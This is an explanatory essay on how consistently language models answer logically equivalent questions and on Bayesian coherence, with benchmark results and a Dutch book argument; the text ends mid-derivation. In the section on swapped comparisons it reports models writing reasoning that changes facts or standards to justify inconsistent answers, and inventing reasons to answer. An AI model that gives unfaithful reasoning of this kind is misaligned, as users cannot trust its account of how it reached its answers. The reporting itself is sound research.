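# Do language models give the same answer to logically equivalent questions, and what this means for Bayesian rationality

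## What it means to answer two phrasings consistently

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and all of today's chat assistants are built on one. People ask these systems factual questions and how likely future events are. Almost any such question has several equivalent wordings, and a model's answer sometimes changes with the wording. For example, a model may answer no when asked whether a certain river lies south of a certain salt flat, and no again when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. It may also assign a high probability to both a claim and its denial.

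Such contradictions matter in practice because software increasingly acts on a model's answers. They also bear on whether a model has credences, the degrees of belief from 0 to 1 that Bayesian accounts of rationality use to describe an agent. A credence attaches to the claim a sentence makes, so it should stay the same when only the wording changes. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model whose probabilities change with the wording has credences at all.

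### Five ways of putting one claim

A proposition is what a sentence claims about the world, and different sentences can express the same proposition. Suppose "Saturday will be warmer than Sunday" refers to the highest temperature in Oslo on each day of a particular weekend. Then "Saturday's high will be above Sunday's" expresses the same proposition in different words. Two sentences are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances, as these two are. The simplest case is a paraphrase, which rewords a sentence without changing the proposition or adding a negation.

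The complement, or negation, of a proposition is true exactly when the proposition is false. The table lists five phrasings of the weather claim and shows how someone must answer each one to be consistent if they say yes to the plain version or give it a probability of 0.7.

| Wording | Relation to the plain claim | Yes or no | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday will be warmer than Sunday. | (the plain claim) | yes | 0.7 |
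| Saturday's high will be above Sunday's. | paraphrase | yes | 0.7 |
| Saturday will not be warmer than Sunday. | complement | no | 0.3 |
| It is not the case that Saturday will not be warmer than Sunday. | double negation, equivalent | yes | 0.7 |
| Sunday will be warmer than Saturday. | comparison with its terms swapped | no | at most 0.3 |

The last row is looser than the others because the two days might tie, which would make both the plain claim and the swapped claim false. A person can therefore deny both without contradiction, but can't consistently affirm both. A clean test has to exclude ties. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, did so for several thousand pairs of comparisons, discarding any pair where the same answer to both questions would not be a contradiction. The river and the salt flat come from their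 work. The Ajay River is in India and the Salar de Arizaro is in Argentina, so the salt flat is farther south. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that the river was south of the salt flat in 198 of 200 tries, but wrongly denied that the salt flat was south of the river in 126 of 200. In its written reasoning for one of those wrong answers, the model left out the point about hemispheres, which it had used for the first question, and wrote that "south of" means little between continents.

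The word "not" is an unreliable guide to whether two statements are complements. Some complements don't contain it. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) uses 24 miniature worlds with exactly two possible outcomes each, so that in one of them "the token is red" and "the token is blue" are complements. A sentence with "not" in it can also fail to be the complement. The same paper tests negated versions of real fact-checking claims, and some of the pairs also differ in tense or modality, which makes it less clear that their probabilities should sum to one. In English, a negative question such as "Is the label not X?" can also seem to invite a yes, so *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses the clumsier "Is it true that the label is not X?"

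In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) let models answer "Cannot be determined" as well as yes or no. When a question is replaced by its complement, a yes should become a no and a no should become a yes, but "Cannot be determined" should stay the same.

The probabilities a model gives for a claim and its complement should add up to 1. This total is called the complement sum. A sum of 1.2 means the model has assigned too much probability, while a sum of 0.7 means it has left some unassigned and comes closer to denying both the claim and its complement. Researchers usually report the average absolute distance from 1 across pairs, so that sums of 1.2 and 0.8 do not cancel out.

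All this assumes that an event has the same probability however it is described, a condition known as extensionality. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) build this condition into their definitions in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They group wordings by meaning and define an ideal credence over possible states of the world, so wordings in the same group automatically get the same credence. They present this ideal as a standard for comparison and treat whether it can describe any real model as a question to investigate.

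### What can be read off a model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and produces a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The temperature sets how random the pick is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At 1, it draws tokens with the probabilities that the model learned. Zhu and Griffiths explain in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that above 1, the options become more nearly equal in probability. A temperature of zero should therefore give one question the same answer every time, but it doesn't make the answers to two different questions consistent with each other.

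Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Each extra token takes another forward pass, so the model does more computation when it reasons. The final answer also depends on the steps it has written.

An experimenter can get an answer out of this machinery in three ways:

- read the yes or no that the model writes;
- ask for a probability and read the number that the model writes;
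- skip the written answer and look up the probability that the network gives to "Yes" as the next token, usually as a share of the total for "Yes" and "No".

The choice among these three measures matters a good deal because, as Li and colleagues write, "An LLM has no single probability for an answer." They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, 160 short texts with its reasoning mode off. Each text had three possible labels, of which exactly one applied. For every label they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which makes 480 complementary pairs. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. On average, the sums missed 1 by 0.293 when the probabilities were read from the "Yes" token and by 0.122 when the model wrote them out.

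The two readings also erred in opposite directions. On average, the token reading fell short of 1 by 0.264, while the written numbers exceeded it by 0.054. With a cutoff at one half, the token reading rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs and accepted both in only 4. The written numbers accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10. Qwen therefore appears to lean heavily toward no under the token reading but mildly toward yes under the written numbers. Because a contradiction rate depends on the reading method as well as the model, two published rates are hard to compare unless they use the same method.

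Part of the explanation is that the token probability measures how likely the next token is to be "Yes", which depends on more than the weather in Oslo. Some of the probability may go to other ways of saying yes, and some answer words are more common than others. Matta and colleagues also distinguish the randomness of sampling from uncertainty about the world, and say that treating the first as a measure of the second is an assumption that could be false.

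Written numbers have a different weakness, which is that the model generates them token by token and tends to write certain numbers more than others. In the Qwen experiment, 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of all the written probabilities. A model that almost always writes one of those two values will usually produce pairs that sum to exactly 1, and when a pair doesn't, its sum will be off by 0.9.

The readings differ even more when a model reasons before it answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the probability of the first token does not measure the answer a model reaches after working through a problem. Looking up the probability of "Yes" after the model has written its reasons gives a different number. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, tried this with models that predict whether shoppers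 will respond to offers, keeping the model and the facts in the prompt fixed. Writing a short rationale first made the ranking of customers worse in 12 of 13 comparisons. For one model, the chance of ranking a customer who used a coupon above a customer who didn't use one dropped from 0.72 to 0.58. This is company research, mostly on models tuned for retail, and I would not assume the effect is the same size in a general assistant, but it does show that a few sentences of the model's own text can change the reading.

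*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's written or token-based confidence better predicts whether its answer is correct.

### What a Bayesian agent is

A Bayesian agent has credences that obey the axioms of probability, and it updates them on new evidence by a fixed rule. The axioms say that no credence is below 0, that a certainty gets 1, and that if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences. They imply the rule for complements, which is that the credences in a proposition and its negation add to 1. For example, "Saturday will be warmer" and "Saturday will not be warmer" cannot both be true, so their credences add, and one of them must be true, so the sum is 1. Credences that obey the axioms are called coherent. The best-known argument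 for coherence is that an incoherent agent will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to it but together lose money whatever happens.

The rule for change is conditioning on the evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, set it out in the usual terms: the agent starts from a prior, its credence in a hypothesis before the evidence, and arrives at a posterior, its credence afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is

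P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose the prior probability of a warmer Saturday is 0.7, and a forecaster then predicts a warmer Saturday. This forecaster makes that prediction 80% of the time when Saturday turns out warmer and 30% of the time when it does not. The probability of the prediction, P(E), is (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65, so the posterior is 0.56 / 0.65, or about 0.86.

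An agent asked the negated question would start from 0.3 and end at 0.09 / 0.65, about 0.14, so the two posteriors still sum to 1. Conditioning always preserves this sum, so if a model's two answers are consistent before some piece of evidence and inconsistent after it, the model has not conditioned.

### Consistent, accurate, calibrated

Consistency depends only on how answers relate to each other, so one can check it without knowing any facts about the world, which one would need to judge accuracy. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of an agent that assigns a fair coin a probability of 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, which is coherent but wrong. Probabilities that exactly match the true frequencies, however, must be coherent.

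A model can also be consistent while telling its user nothing about which statements are true. If it answers 0.5 to every question, its probabilities for a statement and its negation always sum to 1, as they should. Imel and Qi note that such a model's Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (counted as 1 or 0), is 0.25 on every question.

That model passes the complement test, but when it is asked about three labels of which exactly one applies, its answers sum to 1.5 instead of 1. Passing the test is necessary for coherence but far from sufficient. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text, and found a milder version of the same problem. Its complement sums differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average, but its probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14.

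Calibration is also different from consistency. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is a property of averages, so a calibrated forecaster can still contradict itself in every single case. For example, suppose the signs favor a warmer Saturday on ten of 20 weekends, and nine of those Saturdays are warmer. On the other ten weekends the signs are mixed, and five Saturdays are warmer. For the plain question, a model gives 0.9 on the first ten weekends and 0.5 on the rest, which is perfectly calibrated. For the negated question, it gives 0.3 every time, whatever the signs. This is also perfectly calibrated, because six of the 20 Saturdays are not warmer. Yet the complement sums are 1.2 on half the weekends and 0.8 on the other half, when they should all be 1.

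Published scores do not always separate consistency from accuracy. Gu and Chen count a group of five related questions as consistent only if the model gets all five correct. A model that gave consistent but wrong answers would fail, so their score measures consistency and accuracy together.

### Three views of the contradictions

Matta and colleagues conclude that the confidence estimates of current models cannot be interpreted as coherent probabilities. The strong version of this view is that such a model has no credences a Bayesian could recognize. A rival view is that the demand for consistency is too strong or does not apply to language models. Imel and Qi, for instance, grant that separate requests create separate contexts and that the axioms alone do not require the answers to agree. Others suspect that the model has a coherent view that separate questions fail to bring out. Filbry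 and colleagues offer some support for this, since they found much less incoherence when they asked the related questions within one conversation.

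## How often current models contradict themselves

How often a model contradicts itself depends mainly on how the second question differs from the first. In a test with swapped comparisons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself in two of 4,834 pairs when it reasoned before answering. In a test that inserted "not" into open questions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer about 40% of the time. Most of the other results fall between these two rates.

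### Rewritten logic puzzles

In April 2026, Gu and Chen ran five models, two of them both with and without reasoning mode, on 350 short logic puzzles. Each puzzle in their benchmark, CRTBench, has a base question and four rewrites, which together make up a family. One base question gives two premises, that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Its rewrites are:

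- a contrapositive, which replaces the first premise with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The two conditionals are logically equivalent, so the answer is still yes;
- a double negation, "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?", where the answer is also yes;
- a negation flip, which asks whether the ground is not wet and so turns the answer into no;
- a passive version, "Is the ground made wet?", which is meant as a plain paraphrase.

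A few other families apply De Morgan's laws, by which "not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A and not B", and others rephrase statements about "all" and "some".

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. Gu and Chen call the second figure family consistency. A family can fail this measure even if its answers agree, because they may all be wrong. In 38.6% of families (98.9 minus 60.3), the base answer was right and at least one other answer was wrong, so the answers contradicted each other. In another 1.1%, the base answer was wrong, and the other four may or may not have agreed with it. Between 38.6% and 39.7% of families therefore contain contradictory answers. The last column of the table gives this range for every model.

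| Model | Base question right (%) | All five right (%) | Families with conflicting answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 38.6 to 39.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 10.6 to 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 12.3 to 13.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 6.3 to 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 8.2 to 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 7.5 to 10.6 |
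| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 1.7 to 3.1 |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures come from contrapositives and double negations. It answered both the base question and the contrapositive correctly in 72.4% of the families that include a contrapositive. The equivalent figure was 84.6% for double negations and 98.7% for the passive voice. Gu and Chen conclude that logical rewrites cause the inconsistency and surface rewrites do not. But the gap is much smaller in some of the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 92.8% on contrapositives and 94.0% on passives, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on contrapositives than on passives.

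Reasoning mode helped GPT-5.4-mini a great deal, raising its score on contrapositives to 94.5%. Telling it to think step by step without switching on reasoning mode raised family consistency only from 60.3% to 61.7%. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% with or without reasoning, failing 47 families each time, but they were mostly different families. With reasoning, failures on stacked negations (such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?") fell from 25 families to three, while failures in the category about "all" and "some" rose from four to 40.

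In those 40 families, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to questions that the premises settled. It gave this answer to 119 of the category's 250 questions and got the other 131 right. The answer was more common for double negations (38 of 50) than for base questions (24 of 50). Base questions, double negations, negation flips and quantifier rewrites account for 114 of the 119 cases. The fifth question type accounts for only five, so at most five families can have received this answer for all five questions. At least 35 of the 40 families therefore contain contradictory answers as well as wrong ones, so reasoning introduced this kind of contradiction while removing another.

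The scores are lower on a similar benchmark, ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 related sets. Its sets test implications as well as equivalences, such as when a model accepts every link in a chain of reasoning but rejects the conclusion. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best was GPT-4.1, which answered 83.0% of the individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets. Across the models, the gap between these two percentages ranged from 36 to 57 points.

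Some of that gap arises because CRTBench counts a set as consistent only when every answer is right, and the sets average almost four questions each. A model that is right 83% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would pass about 49% of the sets. GPT-4.1's result is close to that, so although it often contradicts itself, ordinary errors scattered over related questions could explain most of the contradictions.

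Models also miss contradictions when all the statements are in one prompt. In *LogiConBench*, 14 models received two to five statements, each labelled true or false, and had to decide whether the labels contradicted one another. With two statements and no worked examples, GPT-5 was right 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 74%, where guessing would give 50%. When the models had to list every consistent way to label the statements, GPT-5 got 34% of the lists exactly right and most of the others got less than 1%.

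A program may send a model two related questions with different instructions. Subramaniam's *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* tested four models on 120 pairs of related questions, varying the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models contradicted themselves about twice as often when the two questions had different settings as when they had the same ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions on deductive questions but increased them on abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation of some facts.

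### Paraphrased factual and mathematical questions

Paraphrasing seemed to do little harm in the passive-voice puzzles, which contain all the information needed for the answer, but it causes more trouble when a model has to recall a fact. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematical problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. Human annotators also checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the two questions asked for exactly the same thing. The models answered with random sampling turned off.

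The main measure is the mismatch rate. A grader marks each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A question counts as a mismatch if the mark for the original wording differs from the most common mark across the paraphrases. The highest rates, just over 23%, belong to the two smallest models, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the closed models on factual questions, had rates between 3% and 14%:

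| Question set | GPT-4.1: accuracy on original wording (%) | GPT-4.1: mismatch rate (%) | GPT-4.1: questions with at least two different marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 94.4 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.0 | 3.1 | 15.1 |

These changes don't show up in average accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly with the original wordings and 38.4% by majority vote over the paraphrases, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

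Not every mismatch is a contradiction. A model that answers one wording and declines to answer another is inconsistent about whether to answer, but it hasn't asserted two incompatible things. This matters most on SimpleQA, where some models decline about half the questions. The marks also don't show when a model contradicts itself by giving two different wrong answers, since both count as incorrect. If up to 8% of the paraphrases change the meaning, some of the differences in the last column come from faulty paraphrases. This affects the mismatch rate less because one bad paraphrase rarely changes a majority.

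Faghih and colleagues also tested six sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning. Larger models and models that reasoned first gave more consistent answers, but even these had a considerable mismatch rate.

### Comparisons with the terms swapped

You can reverse a comparison without adding a negation, as in the river and salt flat example. Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 such pairs of questions about, for example, which of two films came out later or which of two books is longer. They told 15 models to reason step by step and collected ten answers to each question.

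A pair of questions counted as a contradiction only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean at least 5% toward yes or toward no. And it had to do worse on the question whose right answer went against that lean. These conditions exclude occasional slips, so the rates below are lower than the share of pairs on which a user would ever see a contradiction.

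| Model | Pairs counted (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning mode | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 0.04 |

These rates hardly depend on the temperature. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 13.1% at a temperature of 0.3 and 12.7% at 1. Accuracy does not fully explain the rates either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally accurate, but their rates differed fourfold. Most models contradicted themselves slightly less often when they were allowed to answer "N/A".

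The written reasoning usually supports whichever answer the model gives. In many of the counted pairs, the model changed a fact between the two questions, for example by giving the same film two different release dates, so that it gave the same answer both times. In others, it kept the facts the same but changed the standard it applied, as with the salt flat. A user who saw only one of the conversations would find nothing wrong with the argument's form.

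Longer reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when Arcuschin and colleagues raised the limit on its reasoning from 1,024 tokens to 64,000. At the lower limit it sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but at the higher one it made up reasons to answer yes or no.

### Questions with "not", and questions about wrong answers

The newest evidence concerns open questions instead of yes/no ones. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Almost any city except Madrid would be a right answer to the negated question. They looked only at cases where the model had answered the original question correctly, so a model that repeated its answer had contradicted itself.

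Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 39.7% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%. Among six openly available models, the rate ranged from 37.4% for Gemma 3 27B to 71.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Models were more likely to repeat answers they had given with high confidence. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

Few people have any reason to ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may have learned to treat such a question as a typo. The figures show that adding "not" often fails to change the answer, but they probably overstate how often this would happen with a negative question that someone wants answered.

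A more natural case is using a model to mark a list of candidate answers. The user can ask which answers are correct or which are incorrect, and each candidate should appear on exactly one of the two lists. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) put both questions to six models. One problem was to find the largest whole number n such that 101 times n squared is at most 10,000, from the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. When asked which answers were correct, GPT-4 chose only 9, which is right. It then listed 9, 10 and 11 when asked which were incorrect, so 9 was on both lists and 7 and 8 were on neither.

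Ahn and Yin score this by comparing the answers the model called correct with those it did not call incorrect. The score is 0 if the two sets match and 100 if they have nothing in common, as in this example. GPT-4 averaged 40, the best result, and Llama 3 8B averaged 80, the worst. A model that leaves one wrong option off its list of incorrect answers also gets a partial penalty, so the score is not the percentage of questions with a contradiction. Repeating the test five times changed the averages by less than one point, and replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with synonyms usually changed them by a few points.

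All six of those models are now old. The newest closed models in any of these tests are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and Yoon and colleagues gave them only open questions. Among closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest tested on yes/no questions are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. None of the tests includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

### Moral dilemmas

A model can also reverse its moral advice when rewording a question swaps the meanings of yes and no. Suppose one person asks whether to reveal a friend's secret, and another in the same situation asks whether to keep it. If the model answers no to both, both answers could be right if neither course is obligatory, but the model has still advised the first person to keep the secret and the second to reveal it.

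Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested were biased toward answering no, while people were not. They found this in both of their studies, one comparing the models with 474 people on reworded versions of the same dilemmas and the other with 491 people on everyday conflicts from the forum site Reddit. The models also favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did, but this bias affects what the advice recommends and would not by itself make the advice change with the wording. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

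Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that the models' bias comes from how the question is presented, not from a change in moral judgment. Earlier work gives this some support. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choice, although the labels have no bearing on the moral question. Whatever its cause, the bias affects a user who asks once and acts on the answer.

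### Why the answers conflict

Researchers have proposed several causes, and a false claim, such as "Paris is the capital of Spain", helps to tell them apart. Three hypothetical models could all have the right information but handle questions about this claim badly in different ways. One leans toward the word "yes", another agrees with whatever claim the question contains, and the third ignores negation, including the word "false".

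| Question | Right answer | Leans toward yes | Agrees with the displayed claim | Ignores negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Paris is the capital of Spain? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Is it false that Paris is the capital of Spain? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Is it true that Paris is not the capital of Spain? | yes | yes | yes | no |

A model that leans toward "no" would also give the answers in the last column. Asking about Madrid would distinguish this bias from ignoring negation, since a model that ignored negation would then answer "yes" every time.

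Several results suggest that models have trouble with negation. GPT-5.4 did worst on stacked negations unless it reasoned first. Yoon and colleagues found a possible reason why models repeat their original answer when a question is negated. They identified a shift in Gemma 3 12B's internal activity that occurs when a question contains a negation. Removing the shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where the model had correctly changed it. The shift weakens the original answer and strengthens a default alternative of the same kind, such as Paris when the answer is a city. A strong enough original answer would remain the top answer even after being weakened, which would explain why models most often repeat the answers they are most confident in.

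Ahn and Yin found that models with higher scores on their test also made more errors on a separate test of negation. The correlation was 0.67, but with only six models this is weak evidence. GPT-4's score improved when they added a sentence reminding it that the incorrect options are the ones that differ from the correct ones.

Trouble with negation cannot fully explain the contradictions, because models also contradict themselves on swapped comparisons, which contain no negation. Some apparent mistakes with "not" are also reasonable readings of English, because a negative question can sound like a prompt to answer yes. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, avoided this ambiguity by attaching "not" to the name, asking in effect whether somewhere other than Beijing is the capital of China.

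*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) measured how much this ambiguity matters. It tested 29 models, mostly with reasoning off, on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Some negated questions began "Is it incorrect that" and others "Is it not correct that". On these and a similar pair of wordings, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time when the negation was part of the adjective and 21% of the time when it was a separate "not". Its share of yes answers rose from 10% to 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed by about as much. Because the wording is ambiguous, those yes answers may not all be logical errors.

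The same study provides the broadest evidence that models lean toward one answer. Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately on questions where yes was correct and questions where no was correct, then used the lower accuracy as its score. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a coin toss scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B and the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 answered yes to almost everything, while other small models leaned just as clearly toward no.

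For the strongest models, however, part of this result depends on a questionable scoring rule. Suppose the prompt states only that Savir might be at a party. Hasan and colleagues count "no" as correct when they ask whether it is true that he will probably be there, and "yes" when they ask whether this is false. But the premise leaves the matter open, so answering "no" to both questions may only mean that neither conclusion follows. Claude Opus 4.7 was marked correct on 87% of the plain questions of this type and 25% of the negated ones. For inferences that do follow from the premises, the figures were 89% and 76%.

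The lean in weaker models remains when negated questions are removed. Hasan and colleagues repeated the calculation without them, and still only ten of the 29 models beat chance. The ten included all three closed models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. *LogiConBench* reports a similar case. Given five labelled statements, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 95% of the consistent sets but only 2% of the inconsistent ones, so it must have called nearly everything consistent.

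The source of this lean is less clear. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found the bias toward no in the one fine-tuned to behave like a chatbot assistant, but not in the one without this training. Arcuschin and colleagues found something close to the opposite with factual comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B without chatbot training had a contradiction rate of 3.25%, while the chatbot Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 2.09%. However, these models come from two different releases of Llama, and questions about film dates may differ from moral dilemmas in this respect. Chatbot training may create a lean on moral questions, but it can't cause all contradictions, because the model without it also contradicted itself.

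There is less direct evidence that models agree with whatever claim a question displays. In the results of Hasan and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B comes closest to this pattern, accepting the displayed conclusion more often than not for both valid and invalid inferences and for both the "correct" and "incorrect" wordings of the question. The scoring problem just described affects one of those four conditions, so this is suggestive at best. DeepSeek R1 32B answered yes to 98% of the questions that began with phrases such as "Is it incorrect that". Agreeing with the displayed claim would have meant answering no, so this model leans toward the word "yes" itself.

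Arcuschin and colleagues also consider whether different wordings may lead a model to recall different facts. If it recalls one release date when a film comes first in the question and another when it comes second, its answers can conflict without any lean toward yes or no. They think a lean is more likely, partly because they could detect some of it in the networks' internal activity before the written reasoning began. Their rates can't distinguish the two explanations, because they counted only pairs whose errors went in the direction of the lean. The paraphrase results of Faghih and colleagues fit the recall explanation better. They come from open questions, where a lean toward yes or no can't affect the answers, and GPT-4.1 was least stable on the obscure facts that it mostly got wrong.

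## The argument that a rational agent must answer all phrasings alike

A model may contradict itself because it leans toward one answer, mishandles "not" or recalls different facts, but in each case its answers cannot all be right. The first of the three views holds that no rational agent answers this way, and that a model that does may have no credences at all. The arguments for this view come from the philosophy and mathematics of probability and are older than language models.

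In separate chats, Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely China was to blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 1, 2026, and how likely it was not to. The model answered 35% and 88%, which add up to 123%. It also gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% when asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures".

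Every chat began with a statement that the model was an expert predictor of future events, and every question asked for exactly one decimal number. The temperature was 0.7, so a second try at the same question could have produced a different number, and chance may account for part of each gap.

### Probabilities belong to events

A probability function assigns a number to each event, which is a set of possible outcomes. The two questions about India and Pakistan describe the same event, the set of all outcomes with at least 1,000 deaths in the conflict before 2027. A function returns only one number for each input, so no probability function can give this event both 0.03 and 0.10. Filbry and colleagues therefore treat extensionality as a precondition of coherence. The probability axioms apply to functions on events, and numbers that depend on how an event is described don't define such a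 function.

One could try to avoid this by attaching probabilities to sentences, as logicians often do. But the axioms of probability apply to sentences as well, and extensionality follows from them. Let A and B be two wordings of one claim. A and "not B" cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so

P(A) + P(not B) = 1.

The same reasoning applies to B and "not B", so

P(B) + P(not B) = 1.

If A and B are logically equivalent, then P(A) = P(B). An agent that gives them different probabilities violates the probability axioms, whether it assigns probabilities to events or to sentences.

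The wordings must be equivalent, and in test questions they sometimes aren't. In one paraphrase pair from the same study, one question asks whether courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots and the other asks whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule for a few months without striking it down, so a model could reasonably give striking down the lower probability. Qwen 2.5 32B gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down. Filbry and colleagues list this as a mistake, but it may not be one. Gemini gave 30% to blocking and 35% to striking down, which is harder to defend on any reading.

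The requirement also assumes an agent that recognises every logical equivalence. No real agent does, but some equivalences are easy to recognise, such as one that depends only on 1,000 being a four-figure number.

### How to bet against an incoherent agent

Extensionality explains why unequal numbers for one event cannot be probabilities, but not why an agent should want its numbers to be probabilities. The best-known answer uses bets. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave it in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937) arrived at it independently in *La prévision*.

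Their argument connects credences to prices. Take a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. An agent with a credence of 0.35 in the event should regard $0.35 as a fair price, which means that it would buy the contract for that much or less and sell it for that much or more. Suppose Gemini's two Taiwan forecasts are prices of this kind, and someone sells the model both contracts:

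| Contract bought | Price | Result if there is a blockade | Result if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 if there is a blockade | $0.35 | +$0.65 | −$0.35 |
| Pays $1 if there is none | $0.88 | −$0.88 | +$0.12 |
| Both | $1.23 | −$0.23 | −$0.23 |

("Blockade" here includes a quarantine.) Exactly one contract pays out, so the model spends $1.23 to receive $1. This is a Dutch book, and the seller can make it without knowing anything about Chinese policy. If the two prices had totaled less than $1, the other party would have bought both contracts from the model instead. At $0.35 and $0.50, for example, the model would collect $0.85 and pay out $1.

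The paraphrases lead to a similar loss. The model buys the contract on a death toll that reaches four figures for $0.10, then sells the contract on at least 1,000 deaths for $0.03. If the deaths occur, it receives $1 on one contract and pays $1 on the other. If they do not, no money changes hands. Either way it has lost $0.07. (In their general formula for this case, Filbry and colleagues have the agent buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, which would guarantee it a profit. The signs need reversing.)

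De Finetti proved that these examples generalize, and economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) states the theorem for a finite list of events in *Revealed Rationality*. An agent's numbers allow a Dutch book if and only if they are incoherent, meaning that no probability function fits them.

A coherent version of the Taiwan pair shows why the second half holds. Take 0.235 and 0.765, which sum to 1. Suppose the agent buys *s* contracts on a blockade and *t* contracts on no blockade, with negative numbers standing for sales. If there is a blockade, its total gain is

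0.765*s* − 0.765*t* = 0.765(*s* − *t*).

If there is none, its total gain is

−0.235*s* + 0.235*t* = −0.235(*s* − *t*).

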